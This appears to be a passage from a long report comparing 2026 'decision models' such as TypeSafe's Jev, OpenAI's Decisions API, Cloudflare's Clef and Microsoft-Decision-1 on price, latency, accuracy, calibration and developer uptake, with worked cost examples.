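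OpenAI chose which customers to feature and had no reason to include one that tried the service and gave up, so the reports can't show what a typical customer gains. They do make it likely that the service can replace a text model in some real products and save a lot of time, since named employees at five companies said it did. The companies had used the service for at most 16 days, unless they had access before the public beta. None of them named Jev as its point of comparison, so the results don't help a developer choose between the two.

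### Was the launch a response to Jev?

Journalists treated the Decisions API as a rival to Jev from the first day. Shipper called it OpenAI's answer to Jev, and the title of 杨's article describes head-on competition between the two. When the public beta opened, Shao (2026) described it in *Jev, an AI for making quick decisions, has been a viral hit* as a competing product that had arrived just three weeks after Jev. Webrazzi's *OpenAI, Jev'e rakip hızlı karar alma aracı Decisions API'ı genel kullanıma açtı* (2026) also presents it as Jev's rival. Palazzolo made a similar judgment about the whole conference in the title of her newsletter, *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up*.

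This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from the dates and the similar products. According to 智东西, TechCrunch's 22 October report was mainly about the release: OpenAI had opened the service to all customers, and some responses now took 100 to 180 milliseconds instead of one to three seconds. 智东西 itself added the remark that competition in decision models was heating up.

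Handa's account is better evidence, because a company has little to gain from falsely crediting a much smaller rival with an idea. He said that when his team saw Jev, it realized how many potential uses such a model had and then decided to adapt Luna. Adapting an existing model also makes the timing plausible. Two weeks could be enough to preview a new way of running Luna, though it is very little time to train, test and announce a new model.

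The matching question types are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Willison found the design of the two services very similar, "at least conceptually". But yes/no, pick-one and rating questions have been standard in surveys for decades, so a team that had never heard of Jev might well have chosen the same three.

OpenAI had run a classification service for developers until December 2022, when it shut the service down and left them to do the same work with its text models. So it probably already knew that software needs classification, and it seems to have concluded from Jev that developers wanted a separate product for it.

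OpenAI gave a different reason for the service in its announcement. It said that applications and agents make many small decisions, such as how to classify an input or where to send a request, and that the delays and costs add up. The GPT-Live integration shows that OpenAI had a use for quick decisions in its own products. But the delays and costs were just as real before September, so they do more to explain why the service is useful than why OpenAI released it when it did.

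OpenAI also has a commercial reason, which it has not given. Before Jev, developers who wanted flexible classification often paid for a text model, and some of that money went to OpenAI. Ramp now pays 30% less than it did with ordinary Luna, so OpenAI earns less from this work unless Ramp sends more requests. A company is more willing to accept lower revenue if it expects to lose the work to a cheaper rival otherwise.

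When the beta opened, OpenAI charged more than twice as much as TypeSafe per input token, according to Willison's figures. If it wanted to keep such customers, it was presumably relying on image input, the connection to GPT-Live and the convenience of buying from a company that many developers already paid.

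## Price, speed and accuracy of Jev and the Decisions API

Both vendors charge for the text a developer sends and nothing for the answers. In October 2026, according to Willison, a million input tokens cost 4.2 cents with Jev and 10 cents with the Decisions API. OpenAI does charge for output when GPT-6 Luna writes ordinary text, at a rate of 50 cents per million tokens in its price list, *Flagship models*, as of 12 October.

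The two services compared as follows in late October 2026:

| | Jev | Decisions API |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $0.042 | $0.10 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | No known discount | $0.01 |
| Output | Free | Free |
| Input types | Text and structured data; images as an experimental feature | Text, images and structured data |
| Questions per request | Total request size limited to 64,000 tokens at launch | 400 |
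| Processing regions | Confirm with TypeSafe | United States and European Union |
| Data retention | Confirm with TypeSafe, which says it does not train on queries that developers choose to share | Zero retention for eligible customers |

OpenAI's price list adds 10% for processing in a chosen region. The available regions may change quickly. OpenAI's *release notes* (2026) have a 10 November entry on regional processing for GPT-6 Luna, 19 days after the Decisions API became generally available. A company with contractual limits on where its data goes should have whichever vendor it uses confirm the last two rows of the table in writing.

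### The cost of a million requests

If the online shop sends a million requests of 2,000 tokens each, it uses two billion tokens. These would cost $84 with Jev, at $0.042 per million tokens, and $200 with OpenAI, at $0.10 per million.

Caching can make the Decisions API cheaper than Jev. If 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens are the same in every request, perhaps because the shop always includes its returns policy, OpenAI charges the full rate only for the other 500. The new text costs $50 and the repeated text $15, for a total of $65, while Jev still costs $84.

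OpenAI is cheaper than Jev when more than about 64% of the input comes from the cache. If the cached share is *s*, a million tokens cost 0.10 × (1 − *s*) + 0.01 × *s* dollars with OpenAI, or 0.10 − 0.09*s*. This equals Jev's price of $0.042 when *s* = 0.058 ÷ 0.09, or about 64%. In the earlier example of a 3,000-token policy sent with 200 tokens of new text, the cached share is 94%, and a million tickets cost $50 with OpenAI and $134 with Jev.

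This calculation assumes that Jev and Luna split the same text into the same number of tokens, but their tokenizers may differ. The break-even share would fall to about 55% if Jev used 20% more tokens than Luna, and rise to about 74% if it used 20% fewer. Without caching, Jev would remain cheaper unless it used almost 2.4 times as many tokens as Luna.

It also assumes that TypeSafe gives no discount for repeated text and that OpenAI can cache it. OpenAI's text services have traditionally cached only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, and only the opening text that is identical across requests. A 300-token support message with a one-line question would be too short to cache under that rule.

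The $65 figure leaves out the cost of filling the cache. OpenAI charges $0.125 per million tokens to write text to Luna's cache, 25% more than the normal input price, and the service has to write the policy again whenever the stored copy has expired. If 95% of requests find the policy in the cache and 5% have to write it, the total rises to about $74. At a hit rate of 89%, OpenAI costs the same as Jev. If every request arrived after the cache had expired, the shop would pay $237.50, more than it would without caching. Caching therefore suits a shop with a steady flow of tickets better than one with a few an hour.

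Some real workloads repeat most of their input from one request to the next. Judging by its cost, Islam's banking test used about 1,800 tokens per message. Customers' messages to a bank are usually a sentence or two, so the list of categories and the instructions must account for most of those tokens.

A developer using Jev can save on repeated text by putting several tickets in one request. With 20 tickets of 500 tokens each and one copy of the 1,500-token policy, a request has 11,500 tokens, or 575 per ticket. A million tickets then cost about $24 with Jev. Doing the same with OpenAI's service would reduce the price to about $51, even with the policy cached, so Jev would again be cheaper. But tickets have to wait until there are 20 of them, and Jev becomes less reliable as its input gets longer.

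For most companies, these amounts are small compared with the cost of mistakes. The difference between $84 and $200 is $116 per million requests. In the earlier example, where a wrong automatic answer cost the shop $20, six extra errors in a million requests would cost $120, more than the saving. Price should decide the choice only for a developer who has already found the two services almost equally accurate, or whose errors cost almost nothing.

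### What the speed claims measure

TypeSafe advertises that Jev answers in under 700 milliseconds and is up to 200 times faster than some frontier models. OpenAI says the Decisions API responds in about 150 milliseconds, and at general availability advertised it as up to ten times faster than Luna through the Responses API.

TypeSafe's speed multiple of 200 is larger than OpenAI's multiple of ten mostly because TypeSafe's comparison is with a much slower model. If Jev takes 0.7 seconds, a model 200 times slower takes 140 seconds, and even if Jev takes 0.45 seconds, the slower model takes 90. A frontier model would normally take that long over a simple question only if it reasoned at length before answering. Ten times OpenAI's 150 milliseconds is 1.5 seconds, an ordinary time for a small text model.

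The times in milliseconds are easier to compare, but they don't show which service is faster, because "under 700 milliseconds" is an upper limit and "about 150 milliseconds" is a typical value. The companies also don't give figures for the same request size or the same distance between the developer's computer and the vendor's servers.

Measured latency depends a lot on those conditions. Jevals measured a median latency of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds for Jev. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) reports a median of 0.65 seconds and a p95 of 0.72 seconds for the same version, using a server in Germany that sent one request at a time. The two sites asked different questions, and their distance to TypeSafe's servers may also have differed. Their medians differ by about 0.2 seconds, which is longer than the total response time OpenAI gives for its service.

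OpenAI's service is probably faster. Most of the response times reported by OpenAI and its customers are well below 0.3 seconds, while both independent medians for Jev are above 0.4 seconds. But the people who reported OpenAI's figures were promoting the service, and a developer in another region could see a different result.

Ably, a company that sells infrastructure for real-time apps, demonstrated Jev's speed with the video game Pong. In 12 seconds, Jev made 47 decisions, or one about every quarter of a second, while chat models made two or three, or one every four to six seconds. Pong makes the effect of latency easy to see because the ball keeps moving while the model works, and may already have passed the paddle by the time a chat model chooses a direction.

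The Pong demonstration compared Jev with chat models, so it doesn't show whether Jev is faster than the Decisions API. It also isn't a good test of judgment, because a few lines of ordinary code can calculate where the ball will land, and a developer making a real Pong game would use that code.

### JevBench

JevBench is the most detailed independent test of Jev from the weeks after its launch. It comes from Benchmark Heaven, a website that compares the prices and abilities of AI models. Version 1.2, scored on 20 September, tested 21 systems on 534 decisions each. It did not include the Decisions API, which OpenAI announced nine days later.

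Jev got 100% of the test's 72 easy decisions right, 99% of the 96 standard ones, 94.5% of the 146 in which it had to judge an answer, and 74.1% of the 220 hard ones. Benchmark Heaven weights these groups at 14%, 28%, 28% and 30%, which gives Jev a score of 90.4 for what the site calls intelligence. Most of the lost points come from the hard group, so a developer should expect accuracy above 90% on simple questions and below 90% on difficult ones.

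Intelligence is one of four scores, alongside calibration, speed and cost. Benchmark Heaven multiplies the four together and takes the fourth root, a calculation known as a geometric mean. A system with one very low score does worse under this method than under an ordinary average. Jev came first with 75.4. Two of the ordinary text models in the test had different strengths:

| System | Overall | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost |
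|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 75.4 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning | 66.2 | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.8 | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 |

Jev is cheaper and faster than these two models, but both beat it on intelligence and on calibration, the quality TypeSafe emphasizes most. A company that makes a few thousand important decisions a month would have good reason to prefer either of them, while one that makes millions of small decisions might prefer Jev.

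GPT-5.6 Luna is from the generation before the model behind the Decisions API, so its result gives a rough idea of how OpenAI's service might have done. It cost $0.242 per thousand decisions. Decisions averaged about 950 input tokens, so a thousand would cost $0.095 at the Decisions API's price. Systems that cost about that much received cost scores of around 40. With that cost score and its other scores unchanged, GPT-5.6 Luna would have scored about 72 overall, still behind Jev. It would have matched Jev if its speed score had also risen from 78 to 93.

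Accuracy is the least certain part of this estimate. In JevBench, GPT-5.6 Luna could reason briefly before it answered, and the Decisions API probably gets much of its speed by skipping that step. Answering immediately could make GPT-6 Luna less accurate on hard decisions, though it is a newer model and might make up for the loss.

By 5 October, Jev had fallen from first place to third with a score of 72.1, behind Cygnet (73.7) and Winnow-12B Q8 (73.2), according to a survey of open decision models on PyTorchKR, a Korean developer forum. TypeSafe had not yet released a new version of Jev, so the drop of more than three points probably came from changes in the test or in measured speed. Differences of a point or two between systems therefore deserve little weight.

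The same survey covers the Decision Index, which scores 70 models on 38 benchmarks and leaves out price and speed. Jev scored 57.91, ahead of every open model, though the closest open model was less than half a point behind.

### A direct test on 100 conversations

*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha and Husain, 2026) tested Jev and the Decisions API on the same 100 logs of conversations and actions by an AI agent that handles apartment rentals. People had labeled each log as a pass or a failure. For example, the agent might have failed to book a viewing, or failed to pass a conversation to a human when it should have. Six decision models then estimated the probability that each log contained a failure.

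OpenAI's service separated failures from passes best, with the least overlap between its probabilities for the two groups and the highest F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged logs that contain a failure, and recall, the share of all failures that the model flags. It is twice their product divided by their sum, so a model with 90% precision and 50% recall gets an F1 of 0.64, while one with 80% on both gets 0.80.

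Saha and Husain also set 80% on both measures as the minimum for an automatic alert system. The Decisions API and models from Perplexity and Liquid met it, but Jev did not.

In this test, Saha and Husain compared the models across thresholds instead of relying on the usual 0.50. A model that gave every failure a probability of 0.40 and every pass 0.10 would catch no failures at a threshold of 0.50 but make no mistakes at 0.30. Jev therefore did not lose simply because its probabilities ran too low or too high.

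This is the best available evidence on which service is more accurate, and it favors OpenAI, but it covers only one task and 100 logs. If half the logs contained failures, a model with a measured recall of 80% could easily have a true recall between about 69% and 91%. A model that just missed the minimum might meet it on another 100 logs.

The task may also have suited Jev badly, because it posed a broad question about a lot of text, namely whether anything went wrong in a long conversation. TypeSafe advises developers to break up hard questions. Here that would mean asking separately whether the customer requested a viewing, whether the agent confirmed a time and whether the customer asked for a person, then combining the answers in code. Jev did receive a more structured version of the instructions than the other models, but it still had to look for any failure. The test also used version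 1.13, which TypeSafe replaced in October.

These objections don't matter much to a developer who wants to ask one broad question and get a usable answer, because having to break up the question is itself a drawback of Jev. The result is much weaker evidence for someone sorting short support tickets.

### Accuracy and calibration on search results

Jev's probabilities can be badly wrong even where it ranks cases well. Lin (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, had Jev score how relevant documents were to search queries, then compared its probabilities with human judgments. Only 66% of the query-document pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 in a 2021 test set were relevant, whereas accurate probabilities would have put the figure above 90%.

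Jev was nevertheless good at putting relevant documents above irrelevant ones. Across eight public collections, it did this better on average than the older language model FLAN-UL2 and three models built for ranking search results.

Lin removed much of the calibration error with a correction with two adjustable numbers, fitted on 2,257 labeled pairs from a 2019 test set. Such corrections typically stretch or shrink the whole scale, then shift it up or down. The correction also worked on the 2021 data, so the error was fairly consistent. After the correction, Jev had a lower average squared error than FLAN-UL2 and the three ranking models, mainly because it better distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

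Lin used the corrected probabilities to decide how many results to show for each query, choosing the cutoff with the highest expected F1. A fixed list of ten includes irrelevant documents when only three are relevant, and leaves out relevant ones when there are 30. Lin's method worked better than always showing ten results and as well as a threshold tuned on labeled data.

A correction that only stretches and shifts the scale doesn't change the order of the cases. If a model gives a harmless message a higher spam probability than a real piece of spam, it will still do so after the correction. So when a developer has labeled data, poor calibration is often easy to fix, but poor separation requires a better question or a different model. The Saha and Husain result therefore matters more than Jev's overconfidence in Lin's test when choosing between the two services.

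Lin's comparison included two open-weight decision models but not OpenAI's Decisions API, and Islam ran the banking test before the API was open to the public. Their results therefore can't show whether Jev or the Decisions API is better calibrated.

### A test a developer could run

A company can answer this question for its own data at little cost. The shop could take 1,500 recent tickets and have staff label the right team for each. It would use 500 of them to correct the probabilities and choose a threshold for each service, and the other 1,000 to compare the services. At 2,000 tokens per ticket, running all 1,500 would cost about 13 cents with Jev and 30 cents with OpenAI. The labels would cost $1,500 if each human check costs $1.

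The shop should send both services the same tickets, options and definitions. It should request a specific version of Jev, so that an update halfway through doesn't spoil the comparison. It should also send the requests from the servers it will use in production, alternating between the two services, and record the median and p95 latency of each. The bills will show how many tokens each company counted.

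Part of the test is worth repeating with the options reordered and the questions reworded, because a small lead that reverses under different wording doesn't show that one service is better. On yes/no items in JevBench's judging group, one small open-weight model fell from 72% correct to 21% when the options were reversed. *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026) compared eight decision models on sensitivity to the prompt as well as accuracy, latency and cost.

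To compare accuracy, the shop can count only the tickets that one service got right and the other got wrong. Suppose OpenAI alone is right on 45 of the 1,000 tickets and Jev alone on 25. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur in only about one test in 40. With 100 tickets, the equivalent split would be about five to two, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly half the time.

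The total cost at each service's chosen threshold matters most to the shop. Suppose one service handles 800 of the 1,000 tickets automatically and makes ten mistakes. At $20 per mistake and $1 for each of the 200 human checks, the total is $400. If the other handles 900 and makes 22 mistakes, the total is $540. The first service is the better choice even though it leaves twice as many tickets to people, and the few cents' difference between their API bills doesn't change that.

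## Decision models from Amazon, Cloudflare and other companies

The shop could test more than two services. Amazon and Cloudflare both released decision models on 1 October 2026, 16 days after Jev and two days after OpenAI announced its service. Microsoft followed on 9 October. Amazon and Cloudflare published their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and resell them. A company can therefore run these models on its own machines, which neither TypeSafe nor OpenAI allows with theirs.

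### Amazon's Strands Decider

Amazon's first decision model, Strands Decider 2B, came from the team behind Strands Agents, the company's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. *Introducing Strands Decider 2B* (Nonato de Paula, 2026) recommended the model for experiments and local development. Webrazzi's *Amazon'dan Jev’e rakip açık kaynaklı karar modeli* (2026) described it as inspired by Jev and small enough to run locally. Its roughly two billion parameters take up about 4 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. The download is free, so users pay only for hardware and electricity.

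Amazon's launch chart used results from JevBench, the independent test that Jev had led in September. The chart reportedly left out both Jev and the version of Strands Decider that Amazon planned to release. If so, developers couldn't use it to compare Strands Decider with Jev or to judge how well the release version would perform.

Within six weeks, Amazon added four models built on Gemma 4, Google's family of open-weight models. On 23 November it announced version 2, which comes in five sizes, all built on Gemma 4. *AWS Ships Strands Decider v2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the smallest can run on a CPU, without a graphics card. The models accept up to 255 options, the same limit as Jev's, and score all of them in a single pass through the text. Strands Agents' *Blog* suggests comparing the sizes on jobs such as routing requests and checking an agent's actions. A team with labeled cases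 could try the smallest model first and move up a size only if it made too many mistakes.

Amazon also uses a decision model itself. Strands Agents' *Amazon saves millions by replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Strands Decider* (2026) describes how two engineers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6, a text model from Anthropic, with a decision model in a very large internal ticketing system. Faisal reports that the change cut the cost of labeling tickets by 98%.

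Most of that saving probably comes from giving up a large text model. Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.6 at $3 per million input tokens, about 71 times Jev's price, so switching to Jev would have cut input costs by nearly 99% at list prices. Any loss of accuracy would reduce the saving. If labeling a ticket with Sonnet cost one cent, one extra $20 mistake in every 2,000 tickets would cancel it.

### Cloudflare's Clef

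Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of servers that speeds up and protects websites. Workers AI, its service for running AI models on that network, offers two decision models from the October launch. Cloudflare recommends the 27-billion-parameter Clef for the most precise decisions and the 9-billion-parameter Clef-flash where speed matters most. Clef reads text and up to four images, and a request can contain up to 64 questions.

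Cloudflare adopted Jev's request format, including the word "noul" for a yes/no question. According to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, a developer can switch from Jev by changing the model's name and the address the software calls. The software should then run as before, but its thresholds need retesting.

In 43 benchmark runs at launch, Cloudflare measured median latencies of 39 milliseconds for Clef-flash, 209 for Clef and 524 for Jev. Cloudflare's figure for Jev looks fair, since it lies between the medians from Jevals and Benchmark Heaven.

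Cloudflare later made Clef faster and published its latency for requests of different lengths, which TypeSafe and OpenAI do not give with their headline speeds. The median is now 152 milliseconds for requests of about 800 tokens, 305 for about 3,400 and 1,635 for about 16,000. Latency rises with length because a decision model has to read the whole request, even though it writes nothing. At 16,000 tokens, Clef is about as slow as the text models that decision models are supposed to replace.

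At launch, one of the two Clef models had the highest score on seven of Cloudflare's ten benchmarks. The table below adds Clef-omni, a later model:

| Benchmark | Task | Clef | Clef-flash | Clef-omni | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Choosing an agent's tool calls | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 95.8 |
| BANKING77 | Sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.8 | 79.7 |
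| CLINC150+OOS | Sorting requests into 150 categories, or none | 97.4 | 66.8 | 97.7 | 89.3 |
| Amazon ESCI | Judging how well a product fits a search | 57.5 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 55.2 |
| PhishNChips | Recognizing phishing | 79.6 | 75.1 | 73.2 | 62.6 |

The scores for BANKING77, CLINC150 and ESCI are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each category and counts rare categories as much as common ones. Cloudflare reused Jev's launch scores in its later comparison, so the comparison doesn't reflect any gains from Jev 1.14.0.

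Jev's banking score is close to the 79.5% accuracy that Islam found on banking messages, which suggests that Cloudflare tested Jev properly. Clef may have scored higher because it was trained on labeled examples from BANKING77. Classifiers trained on those examples usually reach about 93% or 94%. A model given only the category names normally does much worse, because some categories overlap and only the examples show where the boundaries are. If Clef was trained on such examples, its lead over Jev would probably be smaller on the shop's own categories, which it wasn't trained on.

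Clef-flash's result on CLINC150 shows the risk of choosing a model by its average score. It nearly matches Clef on tool calls and product searches, but on this benchmark it falls more than 30 points behind Clef and 22 behind Jev. On another of Cloudflare's tests, about home appliances, Clef-flash did best, scoring 97.73% to Clef's 82.95% and Jev's 52.27%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 88 cases, of which the models got 86, 73 and 46 right. A test of that size is enough to show a real difference on those cases, but not to predict much about other subjects.

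Cloudflare also ran the workflow tests that TypeSafe had released with Jev. Clef beat Jev in three of the four areas, including invoice processing, where Jev had been weakest. The tests measure agreement with two large text models, so the result doesn't prove that Clef is right more often.

Clef-flash launched at $0.090 per million input tokens, more than twice the price of Jev. Cloudflare has since cut the price to $0.038, slightly less than Jev, and says this required reducing the input limit from 64,000 tokens to 24,000. Only 0.24% of requests had exceeded the new limit, so a developer with a million typical requests would have to send about 2,400 of them to Clef instead, at $0.240 per million tokens. A law firm that sends only long contracts might have to move all its requests.

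Clef-omni, which costs $0.150, also accepts sound and video. In Cloudflare's example, a company uses a photograph, a recording and a video of an installed appliance to check whether the serial number is visible, the unit sounds smooth and the fan is turning. Previously, a developer using a text-only decision model would have had to convert the recording to text, and a speech transcript would omit sounds such as a rattle.

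Clef-omni takes about 300 milliseconds to judge a 21-second clip with sound. Handa's idea of calling the Decisions API on every frame would need about 500 calls for the same clip, which would take 30 seconds if the calls ran one after another at 60 milliseconds each. Clef-omni also processes the frames in sequence, so it can detect that a fan is turning, which a single frame may not show.

### Microsoft-Decision-1 and its successor

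Microsoft made its first decision model, Microsoft-Decision-1, by further training Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight text model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It released the model on 9 October through Foundry, its cloud service for AI models. Microsoft-Decision-1 answers yes/no, multiple-choice and rating questions, and can grade another AI system's replies or actions against written criteria.

*Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that Microsoft's model had the highest accuracy of those compared across 36 benchmarks with nearly 150,000 questions. The runner-up, another decision model, Quyet-1.0-Large, took 4.5 times as long to answer, and OpenAI's text model GPT-6 Sol took 35 times as long. Microsoft kept the benchmarks out of its own training, but it had less control over the data Alibaba had used to train Qwen, which could have included some of them.

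Less than six weeks later, on 18 November, Microsoft (2026) made the successor, Microsoft-Decision-1.1, generally available. It added image input, and Microsoft reported better accuracy and calibration. The company had said in October that it would soon rebuild the model on other models, including its own and OpenAI's, but it built version 1.1 on one of Google's Gemma 4 models.

The new version has more parameters than the old one but runs more than twice as fast. Its Gemma model is a "mixture of experts" that uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, while the old version's Qwen3.5-9B uses all 9 billion. That difference alone could double the speed, and Microsoft also wrote its own software to run the model.

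In Microsoft's tests, version 1.1 averaged 78.8% accuracy on 102 benchmarks and led in seven of nine task categories. The tests included more than 385,000 questions, so luck has almost no effect on the average. But the average is a poor guide to accuracy on any one task, and the shop might see 95% on easy tickets or 60% on difficult ones.

Microsoft charges $0.042 per million input tokens, the same as Jev, and nothing for output. The price rises to $0.046 if the data must stay in the United States, and to $0.050 if it must stay in the European Union or the Asia-Pacific region. A million tickets of 2,000 tokens would cost $100 in the EU, compared with $220 for OpenAI's service without caching. Microsoft also sells the model through OpenRouter and Vercel, two services that give developers access to models from many companies.

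Microsoft also sells OpenAI's service. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026) announced the service's general availability in Foundry on 23 October, a day after OpenAI released it, so a company that already uses Foundry can test both without signing with a new supplier.

The hosted models compare as follows, with the cost of the shop's million requests in the last column:

| Model | Inputs | Price per million input tokens | Cost of a million 2,000-token requests |
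|---|---|---|---|
| Clef-flash | Text, images | $0.038 | $76 |
| Jev | Text; images as an experiment | $0.042 | $84 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1.1 | Text, images | $0.042 | $84 |
| Decisions API, without caching | Text, images | $0.10 | $200 |
| Clef-omni | Text, images, sound, video | $0.150 | $300 |
| Clef | Text, images | $0.240 | $480 |

### Smaller entrants

Besides the large companies, a single researcher built a family of decision models and had written them up by 12 October, less than four weeks after Jev's launch. *StartLux-Decision* (Kuo, 2026) describes models with between 0.8 billion and 27 billion parameters, in two variants named Instant and AutoThink.

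The Instant models answer in one pass, like Jev, but Kuo changed how they process text. An ordinary text model processes each token using only the tokens before it, because the later ones don't exist yet when it generates text. If a question follows a support ticket, the model processes the whole ticket before it reaches the question. A decision model has the complete text from the start, so in some layers Kuo had the model process each token using the tokens after it as well as those before it. On the public part of the Decision Index, the Instant models scored 7.4 to 16.9 points higher than the best open-weight rivals of similar size.

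AutoThink addresses the weakness at dates and arithmetic that Jev shares with other one-pass models. It answers at once when it is confident and writes out its reasoning when it isn't. To train it, Kuo compared the probabilities after reasoning with those of a fixed copy of the model and rewarded any improvement. If the fixed copy gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and reasoning raises this to 0.9, the squared penalty described earlier falls from 0.16 to 0.01, so the reasoning is rewarded. A further penalty discourages overly long reasoning. The training shortened the reasoning by up to 65%, with little change in accuracy.

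Kuo tested this on pairs of questions that differ in one detail, which changes the answer. Under the shop's 30-day refund policy, for example, one customer might write 29 days after buying a lamp and another 35 days after. A model that ignores the dates gives both customers the same answer, so it gets half the questions right but fails every pair. AutoThink beat the Instant models on pairs by 11.5 to 18.4 points.

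The improvement makes latency less predictable, because an uncertain case takes much longer than an easy one. That would be acceptable for refund requests, which can wait a few seconds, but less suitable for Datadog's checks on an agent's commands, since the uncertain commands are the ones that delay a repair.

Other decision models include Solar Decide and the Perplexity and Liquid models in Saha and Husain's test. Google and Anthropic do not seem to have released their own decision models by early December. Google has still played a large part in the competition, since Amazon and Microsoft both now build on its Gemma 4.

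### Using a hosted service or running a model

A developer who wants a decision model can pay a company to run one or download the weights and run it themselves. For most, the hosted service is cheaper. Suppose a server with a suitable graphics processor rents for $1 an hour, or $730 a month. At Jev's price, $730 buys 17.4 billion tokens, enough for 8.7 million requests of 2,000 tokens each. The server would be cheaper only if it handled more than three such requests a second, day and night. A shop with a million tickets a month would pay $84 for Jev, or $730 for a server that would be idle most of the time.

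The calculation is different for a company that already owns suitable machines, or whose task a small model can handle. A model that runs on an ordinary processor may fit on the company's existing servers. The calculation also depends on which hosted model the company would be replacing. At Clef's price, $730 covers only about 1.5 million requests.

Memory determines which machines can run a model. Clef's 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than most single graphics cards hold. Quantization reduces this by storing each parameter less precisely. At four bits per parameter, Clef needs about 14 gigabytes. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) uses a text model compressed this way in its opening example. Rounding the parameters can shift a decision model's probabilities slightly, so a team should choose its thresholds using the compressed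 version.

Software for running these models improved quickly. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on personal computers, added support for decision models in version 0.35. Kuo's models run on vLLM, which companies use on servers, and MLX, which is made for Apple's computers. Cloudflare provides instructions for running Clef with SGLang, another server program.

Data location is the strongest reason for some companies to run a model themselves. A hospital may be unable to send patients' messages to an outside company under any terms, and a regional processing option doesn't help, since the vendor still receives them. A downloaded model can run on a machine without an internet connection, which also avoids network delay.

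Users also control when a downloaded model changes. Cloudflare lowered the input limit of its hosted Clef-flash, but the published weights still accept up to 256,000 tokens. Someone who downloaded them in October can keep using the same model and thresholds for years.

In return, the user has to install updates, watch for failures and provide enough capacity for the busiest hour. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, one hour of maintenance a month costs more than the shop's whole bill from TypeSafe.

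The other reason to want the weights is to retrain the model. TypeSafe doesn't let customers fine-tune Jev, so a shop whose staff sort tickets by unusual rules can only describe those rules in its questions. The shop could instead train an open-weight model on the thousands of tickets its staff have already sorted. This brings back some of the work that decision models were supposed to remove, but the shop can start by using the model without fine-tuning and add labels as they accumulate. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) describes an intermediate option, a service that uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune Clef on a developer's own data. At launch, developers had to sign up to work with Cloudflare on it.

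Cloudflare offers the same Clef weights hosted or self-run, which reduces the risk of choosing wrongly between the two. A team can start with the hosted version and move to its own servers if its volume grows or its lawyers object to hosting, keeping its questions and most of its testing. Jev's users can't run Jev on their own servers, though they could move to a self-run Clef without rewriting their requests.

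### How hard a decision model is to build

TypeSafe worked privately for about two years before it released Jev. Amazon and Cloudflare released competing models 16 days after Jev, and Microsoft released one after 24 days. Kuo built one alone. Some of these developers may have started before September, so the intervals don't measure how long the work took. Still, so many releases in one month suggest that a company with experience in training models can build a working decision model quickly.

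Companies could release decision models quickly largely because open-weight text models were already available. Microsoft started from Qwen, and the tags on the download page for Cloudflare's *clef* suggest that it is based on a Qwen model too. Alibaba and Google had already paid for the expensive part, training a model to understand language. Other companies then had to make the model score a list of options instead of writing text, and train it further on decisions. In Yu and Yao's experiment, a dedicated decision output was no more accurate than ordinary token probabilities, which also suggests that most of the ability comes from the underlying model. TypeSafe's request format was easy to copy too, because it was publicly documented.

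It is less clear whether the rivals have matched Jev's quality. Cloudflare, Microsoft and Kuo each reported leading results on benchmarks they chose, and developers can't combine those results into a ranking. In early October, Jev led open models on the Decision Index by less than half a point. Kuo's gains over other open models were many times larger than that lead, though only on the index's public part. If those gains hold on the full index, Jev lost its lead within a month of launch.

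Calibration may be harder to copy than accuracy. Cloudflare's benchmark scores and Microsoft's averages measure accuracy, and a model can improve on both while its probabilities get worse. Further training on a narrow set of tasks can make a model overconfident, and a developer who relies on thresholds would notice only after many mistakes. Jev's calibration is uneven, so TypeSafe may not have much of an advantage here either. A rival could show that it had caught up by running Islam's banking test and publishing the results.

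## How developers and companies took up Jev and its rivals

An unusually large number of developers tried Jev in September 2026, and it clearly drew more attention that month than its rivals. It is much harder to tell whether developers also used it more than OpenAI's Decisions API, because the best figures date from before most developers had access to the API.

### The first five days

The most solid figure comes from Vercel, a web-hosting company that resells other companies' models through its AI Gateway. Vercel added Jev to the gateway on 16 September, and nearly 13% of the gateway's paid teams used it in the first 24 hours, according to Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*. That was twice the share for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and more than six times the share for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which works out to roughly 6.5% and 2%.

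Vercel could take this count from its own records, and it excluded people with free accounts by counting only paid teams. But it also sells access to Jev, so it had a reason to publicize the result. A team presumably counted as a user after a single request. Vercel wrote that Jev beat every previous launch on the gateway, but its chart includes only recent launches. Shao's report of the 13% in *Fortune* repeated Vercel's count, so it is not independent evidence.

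The comparison with text models also favors Jev. A team already using an older Claude model could wait weeks before moving to Fable 5.1, since the old model still worked. Jev did something most of these teams had never tried, so they had more reason to look at it on the first day. TypeSafe was also still limiting direct access, which may have sent developers to the gateway.

Trying Jev cost almost nothing. Netlify, another web host, added it on 17 September. Firerun's *Netlify's AI Gateway Gets a Model Built to Decide, Not Chat* (2026) reports that Netlify's customers could use Jev without creating a key for it and pay with the credits they already had. At Jev's price, a dollar pays for about 11,900 requests of 2,000 tokens each.

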